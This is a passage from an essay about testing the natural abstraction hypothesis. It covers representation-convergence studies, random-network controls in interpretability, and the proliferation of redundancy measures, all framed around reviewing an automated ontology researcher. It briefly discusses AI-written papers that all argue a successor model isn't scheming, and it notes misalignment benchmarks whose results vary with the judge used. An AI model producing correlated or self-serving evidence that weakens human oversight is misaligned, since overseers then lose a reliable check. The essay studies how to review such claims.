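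An invented game illustrates two further excuses. It is played on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. The player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the player gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half, and the grid resets to a random pattern. One program that plays perfectly stores a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. A much shorter one checks which half the cursor is in and flips the pixel if its colour is wrong for that half. Training that penalises long programs would favour the short program, which uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Training without the penalty might produce the 36 rules, and the defender can then blame the absence of those concepts on the difference in constraints.

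Suppose two players have the same senses, the same grid and the same pressure to be brief, but different goals. Player A scores as before. Player B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the 4 × 4 square in the middle. The author trained no players for this thought experiment, but expects A to form concepts of the two halves and B to form concepts of the rim and the middle, because neither has any use for the other's concepts. If that happened, the defender could attribute the difference in concepts to the difference in goals.

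With all four excuses included, the hypothesis is only that a wide variety of systems converge if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. The author thinks this stretches the meaning of "wide variety" and comes dangerously close to the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, the post's name for the claim that systems converge if they are exactly the same. Each excuse sounds reasonable on its own, as the missing planet did, but none adds a new prediction.

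The post also suggests some ways to rescue the hypothesis. Alex Altair proposed looking at how quickly concepts change as goals change. A small change in goals might alter a system's concepts only slightly, and very different concepts might require enormously different goals. Someone could also try to prove that any agent that succeeds at its goals must be using a particular set of concepts. The author knew of no work of either kind.

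### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth replied in the comments and fully accepted only one of the four excuses. He wrote that systems do have to face mostly the same environment, so a difference between systems from different environments is little evidence for or against the hypothesis. They don't need similar senses, though he expects that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Systems don't need similar constraints or goals either, and Wentworth called a lack of convergence when these differ "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

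Wentworth attached a condition to the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a system's environment, constraints and goals reward fairly general capabilities and that the system actually achieves them. A fully general agent needs to be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment. A narrower or weaker agent uses only some of them, and two weak agents are more likely to use the same ones if they have similar senses or goals. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis still makes a non-trivial prediction about weak agents, because each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak agents may use different members of that set, but researchers shouldn't find them using a continuum of concepts.

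The post's author then asked whether unnatural abstractions are impossible to use or merely impractical. According to the reply, a system can avoid natural abstractions, but only by giving up efficiency or accuracy. It might simulate the world at the quantum level, for instance, and need exponentially more computation or data, or it might use concepts that don't match the world and make wrong predictions.

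This is much better than the four excuses because it specifies observations that would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers might find that capable, general systems in the same environment use different concepts. Or they might find a continuum, with systems tracking every possible mixture of a gear's speed and temperature.

The reply also shows why the pixel game is a weak counterexample. Neither player needs general capabilities, and the grid is a peculiar environment. If the reset sets each pixel independently, no region carries information about another, so the only natural latent (a summary recoverable from each part alone) is a constant. The halves and the rim come entirely from the scoring rules.

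But the game also shows how "a discrete set" could become an empty phrase. Someone could write a scoring rule to reward any pattern of black and white pixels, and there are 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. If a defender added a concept to the set whenever some goal required it, the set would still be discrete because the grid is finite, but the claim would rule out almost nothing. The prediction can be tested only if someone lists the set, or gives a rule for computing it from the environment, before anyone looks inside the players.

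A modified game could do this. Before each round, one hidden coin toss would decide the usual colour of the top half, and another would decide the usual colour of the bottom half. The player would see only a few pixels at a time and have too few steps to visit every square. The toss results would then be approximate natural latents, which can be worked out without examining a player. If Wentworth is right, short programs that score well should keep track of the tosses even when their goals concern the rim and the middle, because guessing the colours of unseen pixels helps them plan. Equally short programs that scored just as well but ignored the tosses would be evidence against his claim.

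### How capable is "sufficiently capable"?

The condition about capability could still make the claim untestable. If two systems with different goals fail to converge, a defender can say that one of them wasn't capable enough, without specifying a threshold. In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote that it was not yet clear which systems the hypothesis covers. Wentworth's working answer at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which describes where a system comes from but not how capable it must be.

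The claim that sufficiently capable AI systems share human concepts can't be falsified if it doesn't specify which concepts or how much capability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe a similar problem with the hypothesis that AI systems improve with scale. The weak version is that a model's error falls as a power law of the computation used in training. This is easy to falsify, since the curve could flatten, but they consider it uninteresting unless lower error brings new abilities. The strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that nobody can falsify this in its current form, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

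The claim that any sufficiently capable system will learn certain concepts is testable if researchers measure capability without reference to those concepts. For example, they could set a threshold in advance for the success rate on a broad set of tasks within a fixed compute budget. A system that passed the threshold but lacked the predicted concepts would be a counterexample. But if researchers treat a missing concept as proof that the system isn't capable enough, no system can be a counterexample.

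Wentworth's account also suggests that as systems in the same environment become more capable, their concepts should overlap more. Researchers can test for this trend without agreeing on a threshold, as long as defenders accept that flat or falling overlap would count against the account.

Other defenders who commented on *Abstractions are not Natural* gave different answers. One would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if analysis in terms of natural latents showed that AI systems represent reality differently, but also thinks the hypothesis holds only under a restricted set of assumptions. Another treats the hypothesis as a matter of degree and attributes more of the agreement between minds to their shared environment than to their internal similarities. A third says that whether abstractions are natural depends on whether "nature" includes the players. If it does, and A and B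 play on the same board, each has to predict the other, so the halves, the rim and the middle are all natural. A fourth calls it "deeply silly" to deny that natural abstractions exist, gives the counting numbers as an example, and expects systems to discover such abstractions given enough time, an expectation that can't fail because it has no time limit.

Whenever the post's author said in these conversations that many systems don't seem to converge, people agreed that this was obvious and moved on to another part of the hypothesis, without treating it as evidence against anything. The author suggested dropping the name "natural abstraction hypothesis" and discussing what is true about the world. This seems like good advice, because although several of the readings are testable, a defender who switches between them can answer any objection. An AI system that has learned from all of these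 arguments could do the same fluently.

### Experiments on convergence

Wentworth has said several times that the natural abstraction hypothesis ultimately needs empirical tests. In April, September and December 2021, he sounded optimistic about running experiments soon, but in 2022 he reported that moving from theory to practice was going a bit slower than expected. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that no major tests had appeared almost two years after he announced the project, since testing the hypothesis was the original reason for developing the theory. They granted that some experiments need theoretical work first, but thought that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the question.

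Much of the recent evidence comes from work on a related idea. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) claims that as neural networks become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Wentworth's account suggests a similar trend, and the result could have contradicted it.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested whether the apparent convergence was an artefact of how researchers measure similarity. It compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with captions. For each image, a local measure takes the 10 images that the vision model places nearest to it and the 10 captions that the language model places nearest to its caption, then counts how many of those images and captions belong together. Unrelated models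 would overlap by about 10/1,023, or 1%. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. The score that unrelated models would get by chance on these measures rises with the models' width, so larger models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

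Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image, recomputing the scores, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are increasingly similar in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them. They proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, limited to the similarity in neighbours.

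Lakatos would ask whether the narrower hypothesis predicted anything new. Gröger and colleagues tested it on video and again found that neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability, but only for the larger video models. They suggested that the smaller ones were a bottleneck and concluded that the convergence extends to video "provided that representations are sufficiently powerful". That may be right, but it is the capability condition again, applied here after they had seen the results.

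Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the correction. They argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of the individual models without comparing any two. When they compared fixed layers instead, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

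Shi and colleagues also point out that the Platonic hypothesis, taken literally, requires models to agree on all distances, while much of its support comes from neighbour overlap, a far weaker form of agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It reports convergence in spanning trees, networks of links that connect all the data points with the smallest total distance. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local evidence. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", though it acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

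All this gives Wentworth some support. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison, neighbour overlap rose with capability even though the vision models had different training objectives, such as classifying images, filling in hidden patches and matching images to captions. But the models all learned from images and text that people chose to record, and researchers would see the same results if networks resembled each other only because they share this data. Neighbour overlap also doesn't test whether concepts form a discrete set, which Wentworth regards as the source of his non-trivial predictions about weaker agents. The SmartVault's predictor is a model that predicts the results of actions, and according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence remains largely unexplored in such models.

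### Questions to ask about an AI-written claim

A reviewer can start by asking which observation an automated ontology researcher's theory rules out. *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) proposes a format for claims that two structures are really the same object. The claim must state an explicit mapping between named parts and have at least one consequence that others can verify, and the verification must come after the claim. The paper is about scientific discovery in general and offers no results to support the format, but the format suits ontology identification well. "The predictor has a natural representation of the diamond" rules out no particular observation. A testable version would be "These activations represent the diamond, so overwriting them won't change the forecast when a photograph covers the lens", because the forecast might change.

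The reviewer should then ask whether a rival theory rules out the same observation. In The Transmitter, Palmer describes a study in which she and her colleagues calculated the most information about the future that a group of retinal cells could carry, and found that real cells came close to that limit. Reviewers were hostile, and she concluded from their comments that she had to check whether a standard textbook model of the same cells would also reach the limit. It didn't, and the paper became much easier to publish. In the vault, the rival theory is that the activations represent only the diamond's appearance, and successful tests on ordinary footage don't count against it.

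A third question is whether the test would also succeed on a randomly initialised network, one with the same architecture but no training. Such a network has learned nothing about diamonds, so a method that finds a diamond in it is finding something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output, by replacing a model's weights with random values. An explanation that barely changes after this isn't explaining the model, and some popular methods failed the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for interpretability in general. For probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a concept from a network's activations, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the typical effects substantially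 smaller.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to rebuild a network's activations from a few patterns in a large dictionary. To find out what a pattern means, they often have a language model describe it, then test whether the description predicts which words activate the pattern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of them with random weights. In many settings, the patterns from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a control that kept the trained weights but replaced the representation of each input word with fresh noise, scores fell to near chance. A plausible explanation is that text has a lot of structure, and a random network passes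 some of it on.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many distinct words activate a pattern. In trained networks, patterns in later layers respond to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts should, while in random networks they mostly respond to only one word or a few. The description test therefore needs to be combined with a measure that random networks fail.

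Other methods are better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders for a trained model clearly beat those for a random one on most measures that use known concepts. The random model scored higher on one measure, possibly because the classifiers in that test were poor. The difference is clearer in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), where the same search that finds readable features in three trained models found almost none in random versions of them. An unsupervised search of the random versions produced one candidate in 600 attempts, and that candidate made no sense.

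Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The second result shows that intervention tests can succeed with a largely arbitrary dictionary. The researchers also built artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. Claims can still hold up when the dictionary is random. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applied this check to its own main finding, that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace in a model's activations,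 and still detected the trace.

Claims about convergence need the same baseline, because shuffling captions shows only that two models share something, and training may not be the reason. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the Platonic hypothesis that if brains share the representation that models converge on, whatever makes models converge should also make them more similar to brains. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared models trained on simple stories, models trained on code, and models with random weights to recordings of brain activity. On one benchmark, the story models scored 0.057 higher than the random ones (p = 0.018, or 0.145 after correction for twelve comparisons). After correction, no comparison with random weights remained significant, but the advantage of stories over code did on two benchmarks. The estimates are too imprecise to show that training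 makes no difference, but someone who looked only at the trained models' scores would have overestimated what training contributed.

A reviewer can apply the same control to the automated researcher itself. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's Claude examines a network's weights and names the task it performs. Some networks are untrained, and the prompt offers "untrained / random weights" as an answer in the same words for every network. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, it is relying on its prior expectations, not on the weights. Reviewers could give an automated ontology researcher both the SmartVault's trained predictor and an untrained copy, without telling it which is which. If it wrote an equally persuasive account of the diamond for each, they could disregard both accounts.

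A researcher could pass this control without having found the diamond. The control would probably rule out a pattern that only reflects what the camera shows now, since random networks preserve much of their input. But a pattern that predicts what the camera *will* show exists only after training, so it would pass. Only a case like the photograph over the lens can distinguish that pattern from the diamond.

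## When is a growing number of frameworks a bad sign?

A reviewer can question only one theory at a time, but an automated ontology researcher could propose a hundred frameworks, each offered as a general account of what it means for a model to represent a diamond. The number of frameworks alone is not necessarily a bad sign. Most of the evidence on this comes from human researchers who have spent sixteen years trying to define one quantity in information theory, closely related to the mathematics of natural latents. A little comes from AI systems that write papers on other subjects.

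### What happens to a framework after someone proposes it

Young fields produce many frameworks for good reasons. In the 1930s, logicians wanted an exact definition of a computable function, meaning one whose values a person could work out by following fixed rules. They had no test for the right definition because the idea they wanted to define was informal. Alonzo Church based his definition on his lambda calculus, Kurt Gödel used systems of equations, and Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a paper tape. By 1937, logicians had proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions. Those proofs are a large part of why people trust the definition today, but someone who only counted frameworks would have seen three rivals in a few years and no winner.

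The number of frameworks that leave the list is more informative than the list's growth. Researchers can eliminate a framework by refuting it or giving it up, or they can merge it with another by proving the two equivalent. If they add A frameworks over some period, eliminate E and merge M, then (E + M)/A is the share of additions offset by eliminations and mergers. For computability this ratio was 2/3, the highest possible value if one of the three definitions has to remain. A ratio near zero is normal in a field's first few years but more worrying after fifteen.

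### One bit or none?

A natural latent has to be recoverable from each part of a system alone, so it consists of information that the parts hold redundantly. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, asked a related question: how much information do two sources, X1 and X2, share about a third variable, the target Y? They divided what the sources reveal about Y into four pieces. R is the redundant information, which either source provides. U1 and U2 are the unique information that only one of them provides. S is the synergy, which takes both, as when one letter contains an encrypted message and another contains the key. The pieces have to add up as follows:

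- I(X1;Y) = R + U1
- I(X2;Y) = R + U2
- I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

Ordinary information theory supplies the left-hand sides of the three equations, but there are four unknowns, so someone has to define one of them. Williams and Beer defined R. For each value the target can take, they calculated how much each source reduces the surprise of that value on average and kept the smaller figure. They then averaged the smaller figures over all the values.

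Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin tosses and the target is the pair (X1, X2). Each of the four possible pairs has a surprise of 2 bits. Knowing either toss leaves two possible pairs, so the surprise falls to 1 bit. Each source therefore provides 1 bit about every value, so R = 1, U1 and U2 are zero, and S = 1.

This result is strange because the tosses are independent. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) traces the problem to the definition, which compares only the amount of information the two sources reveal, without checking whether it is the same information. Here, X1 reveals the first half of the pair and X2 the second half. The paper proposes an extra axiom, the identity property, which requires that when the target is just a copy of the two sources, R equals the mutual information between them, which is zero for independent tosses.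 It also presents a new measure that satisfies the axiom but handles only two sources.

### Why the axioms conflict

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that Williams and Beer's axioms contradict the identity property if all the pieces must also be non-negative. The axioms are that the order of the sources doesn't matter, that a single source's redundancy is its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increases redundancy.

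The proof adds a third bit, X3, which is 1 if the two tosses differ and 0 if they match. The target is all three bits together. Any two of them determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits of information.

- The target is a relabelled version of any two of the bits. By the identity property, any two single bits therefore share as much about it as they tell about each other, which is nothing.
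- X1 and the pair (X2, X3) share 1 bit, because the pair determines X1. The same is true of X2 with the other pair, and of X3 with the other pair.
- Since no two single bits share anything, these are three separate pieces of 1 bit each, which makes 3 bits.
- The target contains only 2 bits, so some other piece must be −1 bit or less.

In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) later tightened this result. They found that the proof relies on the unstated assumption that relabelling the target changes nothing, that it requires the identity property only for independent sources, and that the conflict persists whenever there are three or more sources.

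A different conflict arises with only two sources. Mutual information follows a chain rule: the information about a pair (A, B) equals the information about A plus the information about B once A is known. Matthias and colleagues proved that redundancy can't follow this rule and also satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) proved the same result independently in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. The two tosses from before show the conflict when the target is (X1, Z), where Z records whether the tosses differ. If we start with Z, neither toss alone gives any information about it, so they share nothing. Once Z is known, each toss determines the other, so they share 1 bit about X1, and the total is 1 bit. If we start with X1, the second toss gives no information about it, and once X1 is known the first toss adds nothing, so the total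 is zero. These totals match the two answers in the original dispute.

### Was this stagnation or progress?

By March 2026, Liardi and colleagues had found at least 19 measures of redundancy and no consensus on which is best. They checked each measure against about twenty proposed properties. Thirteen measures satisfy the weaker rule that independent sources share nothing about a copy of themselves, and six, including Williams and Beer's original, do not. Only three measures keep every piece non-negative with three or more sources. All three break the weaker rule, as they must under Matthias and colleagues' tightened theorem. A measure called BROJA satisfies the most properties, 16, but it works only for two sources, where the 2014 conflict doesn't arise.

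Matthias and colleagues argue that impossibility results are progress. They compare theirs to the proof that nobody can square the circle and to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions. A researcher who likes a non-negative measure but wants it to obey the chain rule can now stop trying to fix it. Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to find the largest sets of properties that don't conflict under the known theorems. With two sources, a measure that keeps Williams and Beer's axioms could have every property except the chain rule. No existing measure does, so either someone can build a better one or there are conflicts that nobody has found. That gives researchers something definite to look for, which Lakatos would have counted in the field's favour.

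But on a generous count, researchers have eliminated only two or three of 20 proposals. The 20 proposals became 19 measures because two groups introduced BROJA at the same time. Liardi and colleagues note that the inventors of another measure never intended it as a complete account. A third measure finds unique information in one of two sources even when the sources are identical, which looks like a good reason to drop it, but it remains on the list. A version of the original approach for Gaussian variables became popular despite the defect that Harder and colleagues identified in 2012.

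Most of the 19 measures came after the 2014 theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner say the impossibility led to many more attempts at a definition, and the attempts continue. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) responds to the contradiction that arises with three sources by dropping the axiom that the pieces add up to the whole, and proposes a new framework for systems of three variables. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) returns to the same contradiction. The count of 19 leaves out the many proposals that don't use Williams and Beer's structure.

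The best defence of this record is that "redundancy" has always meant several things. Liardi and colleagues advise people to choose a measure by its purpose. Someone who treats the pieces as information that could be transmitted needs them to be non-negative, while someone who treats them as changes in belief can interpret a negative piece as misinformation. If that is right, several measures should survive, and a low ratio of eliminations is a sign of success. The defence is less convincing for ontology identification, because whoever runs the SmartVault has to decide whether to carry out a plan. If two frameworks equate the diamond with different things in the predictor and give different answers about whether it will still be there, saying that both are useful for some purpose doesn't help with that decision.

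These theorems don't refute the theory of natural latents. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he didn't consider the decomposition useful for his purposes, because it deals with small systems, where he doesn't expect any definition of redundancy to have the properties he wants. He is interested in the limit of large systems. This restriction is reasonable. The conflict persists as sources are added only in the sense that some example of it exists at every size, and physical systems may not contain such examples. But someone would have to show that they don't, and a defender could dismiss any small counterexample with the same appeal to large systems.

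The redundancy measures suggest that human researchers in a field without an agreed test add a little over one new framework a year and eliminate very few, even though they could all check each other's proofs. This base rate comes from only one field, and probably not a typical one, since people tend to write surveys like this when a field has become confusing.

### Two names for one thing

A count of frameworks is too high if some of them are the same. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the assumption that two things differ because their names do. The duplication in BROJA was easy to notice because the two groups published at about the same time, but duplicates can also go unnoticed for years. For example, researchers introduced the separate axiom that adding the target itself to the sources doesn't change a redundancy measure's value, after an earlier paper had already included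 this property in a stronger axiom.

The theory of natural abstractions provides another example. Wentworth once defined redundant information as the information about a system's starting state that survives when its parts are repeatedly redrawn at random, one at a time, each given all the others. He pointed out that this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical procedure. Statisticians usually want information about the starting state to disappear quickly, while Wentworth is interested in what lasts. Recognising the equivalence is useful because statisticians have studied for decades how long that information takes to disappear.

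Frameworks that agree in a special case may not be equivalent. For two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target, four of the redundancy measures give identical answers, including Williams and Beer's and Harder and colleagues'. But for two coin tosses, Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit and Harder and colleagues' gives zero. Someone who had tested only Gaussian examples could have merged frameworks that disagree about the basic question.

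AI systems could help by checking whether one definition implies another. This is often a well-defined task, and Liardi and colleagues have already used a theorem prover for some of it. But it works only if the definitions are precise enough to compare and someone asks for the comparison. If people reward a system for producing new frameworks, it has no reason to prove that its latest one already exists.

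### When frameworks cost almost nothing

Human theorists produce few frameworks partly because each one takes months of work. In one experiment described on a forum, the experimenter gave an automated research assistant two papers, one on sponsored questions in chatbots and one on incomplete contracts, and had four complete new papers about half an hour later. The experimenter then had the assistant work on alignment research, and it produced another 18 papers, starting from various combinations of nine well-known ones.

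The central formula of one of the first four papers concerns a chatbot that can steer users towards a less informative but more profitable query. Steering happens when

0 < ΔV < wΔB

where ΔV is what the user loses, ΔB is the extra revenue, and w is how much the system cares about revenue. If the system simply maximises the user's benefit plus w times the revenue, this follows immediately from the definition. It may be a helpful way to set up the problem, but it tells us nothing about any real chatbot. The 18 alignment papers also resemble one another. Five have audits in their titles and four have "overlap", so half of them seem to be variations on two themes.

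The experimenter wrote that some of the papers' assumptions don't hold and some of their conclusions don't follow, but argued that the papers still have some positive expected value. That may be true if the good ones are worth the effort of finding them. The experimenter proposed sorting the papers through a series of voters, annotators and a committee, who might be humans or AI systems. The experiment didn't test this step, which would have to eliminate the bad papers. None of the papers was about ontology identification, but the procedure didn't depend on the subject.

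The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in computer science and physics post papers before peer review, has already had to deal with this at scale. On 31 October 2025, its notice *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must now include proof of acceptance with their submissions. arXiv presented the change mainly as stricter enforcement of existing rules. According to 404 Media, it described itself as "flooded with papers" and blamed language models for making papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The Decoder reports that the surge had strained arXiv's volunteer moderators. In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model also risk a year's suspension if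 there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist.

Neither rule would do much about a flood of ontology frameworks. The first requires prior acceptance for review articles and position papers, and a paper with its own definitions and a theorem is neither. A careful system can satisfy the second by checking its references. Where the first rule does apply, it moves the work from arXiv's moderators to reviewers at journals and conferences, who must decide which frameworks deserve publication.

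### Ten papers, one piece of evidence

Agreement between ten researchers working separately is usually good evidence for their answer. The agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions was impressive because they started from very different ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agreement between AI-written papers deserves less weight. Copies of a model share weights and training data, and models trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. The papers may also share methods and assumptions, and the same human reviewers, with the same blind spots, may approve them all. In their example, an AI system writes ten papers that each provide evidence that its successor isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so they can all fail if that theory is wrong.

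A standard formula shows how quickly this reduces the value of extra papers. Suppose n estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ten papers and a correlation of 0.9, this is 1.1. At 0.5 it is 1.8, and even a thousand papers would be worth slightly less than two. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect a correlation but no measurement of it, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

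Comparing papers two at a time may also miss the problem. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other even if no pair does. For example, any two of the three bits in the 2014 proof are independent, but all three together contain only 2 bits of information. A reviewer who checked every pair would conclude that there were three separate pieces of evidence.

As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the conclusions of the originals. This would make the research readable and would presumably merge frameworks that differ only in name. But if all the originals share a mistake, the condensed papers will score well by repeating it.

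Reviewers could instead ask for a small case on which the frameworks give different answers. The example of two coin tosses clarified redundancy more than most of the later measures did, because anyone could work out what each definition implied and see that 1 bit was a strange answer. In the vault example, a photograph over the lens could serve the same purpose. If ten frameworks pick out the same activations in every case anyone can construct, reviewers can treat them as one framework until someone finds a case that separates them.

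## When does a changed definition shield a claim from failure?

A case where two frameworks make different predictions is only useful if their definitions stay the same after someone finds it. Suppose a theorist says that certain activations represent the SmartVault's diamond, but the same activations appear when the diamond is gone and a photograph of it covers the camera lens. The theorist could reply that "diamond" always meant a diamond that appears on camera. That saves the claim, but the vault's owners needed a way to tell whether the diamond was still in the vault.

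A changed definition can shield a claim from failure, but researchers also change definitions for good reasons. Most of the evidence on telling these cases apart comes from human work on natural abstractions, where the central definition has changed four times since 2021. Some comes from proofs that people wrote with AI systems in 2026. The distinctions come from the philosophy of mathematics.

### Repair, narrowing and equivocation

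In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos imagines a class discussing Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then someone brings up a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

A defender of Euler's formula for polyhedra can answer the picture-frame counterexample by saying that a picture frame was never a polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It narrows the definition just enough to exclude the counterexample, and the defender can do the same for the next one. A better reply is to find the step in the proof that fails for the frame. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest out flat, which works for a cube but not for a solid with a hole through it. The theorem can then state explicitly that it applies only to polyhedra that can be flattened this way.

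Both replies put the frame outside the theorem, so a critic can't tell repair from narrowing by asking whether the claim now covers less. The repair explains why the frame fails and gives an answer for solids nobody has mentioned yet. It also led to a further result, when mathematicians later found that each hole through a solid lowers the total by 2.

Equivocation, or using one word for different things, can happen without a counterexample. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes this in research on deception, awareness and other human-like behaviour in AI systems, where many papers use the same term but define it differently. One benchmark for "situational awareness" consists entirely of tasks on a Linux computer, while another is mostly question-answering. Scoring rules can also change a definition. When Gupta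 and colleagues scored the same model responses with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Information at a distance

When Wentworth announced his plan to test the natural abstraction hypothesis in April 2021, he defined an abstraction as the information about one part of a system that is relevant far away. In a wooden chair, for example, this is what you can learn about a distant chunk from one chunk of the wood. To run the tests, he needed a program that could compute this information, but calculating it directly is infeasible because a table covering 100 small patches of wood, each with 10 possible states, would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

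Wentworth first tried a linear approximation, which didn't work, and he said so publicly. He kept the definition and proved the telephone theorem, which suggested a method that needs less computation. In the long run, information survives perfectly only if it is carried by deterministic constraints, which are quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of the system. Finding these constraints means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than adding up probabilities over every possible state.

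Wentworth also claimed that for most physical systems, a summary of the far-away information has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He called this "basically proven", though he added that the proofs didn't yet deal with dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that dimension was the whole claim. Wentworth conceded that intuitions from physics had led him to treat "deterministic constraint" as if it implied "low-dimensional", which is arguably false in general. For example, if one string of a million random bits is an exact copy of another, each string determines the other, but the summary is still a million bits long. Wentworth had conflated two properties, only one of which the theorem covered, and no counterexample had prompted a change.

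### Redundancy and minimal latents

The telephone theorem also required someone to decide what counts as far away. Wentworth drew a series of boundaries around part of a system, so that information could travel outwards only by crossing each one in turn. Different boundaries could give different abstractions. To remove this choice, he redefined abstractions in 2022 as redundant information, which survives repeated random resampling of the system's parts. The new definition needs only the probabilities of the system's states.

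Wentworth argued that the new definition includes everything the old one did. Each variable lies on at most one of the boundaries, so redrawing that variable leaves the information on all the other boundaries intact. Chan, Lang and Jenner considered this a sketch and were not sure that anyone could turn it into a proof. He also told them that the first theorem in his post on redundancy had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false.

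A reader raised a different problem with the new definition. Suppose two thermometers give normally distributed readings with a correlation of 0.9. Each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original readings by 0.9, so it falls to 0.12 after 20 redraws and eventually approaches zero. Taken literally, the definition implies that two good thermometers share no redundant information. Information in a large object may fade too slowly for this to matter in practice, but the definition would then need a time limit, which it lacks.

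The failed proof about the exponential family also dates from 2022. Wentworth had generalised an existing theorem to show that a system's probabilities roughly belong to this family if the system has a low-dimensional summary and each variable depends directly on only a few others. He hoped that both conditions would hold when the redundant information was taken as the summary. In May he posted informal arguments for this, and he mentioned a proof in his research update that year, but the step meant to establish the second condition turned out to be wrong. The error did not affect the general theorem, which Chan, Lang and Jenner proved in full, but it removed the theorem's connection to abstractions.

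Wentworth then proposed minimal latents. A minimal latent is the smallest variable that makes all the parts of a system independent of each other. He argued that it also fits the previous definition. If someone knows every part but one, only one part is left to vary, so there is no dependence left to explain. The known parts therefore also make the system's parts independent, and because the minimal latent is the smallest variable that does this, it can't contain anything that the known parts lack. This is true whichever part is left out, so redrawing any single part leaves the minimal latent intact. This argument was informal too, but Chan, Lang and Jenner thought it promising that several plausible definitions seemed to lead back to redundancy.

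Wentworth's changes to the definition look more like repair than narrowing. He made them to remove an arbitrary choice of boundaries, and each time he argued that the earlier abstractions carried over. But those arguments were mostly sketches, so nobody could be sure which earlier claims still held.

### Two things called a natural latent

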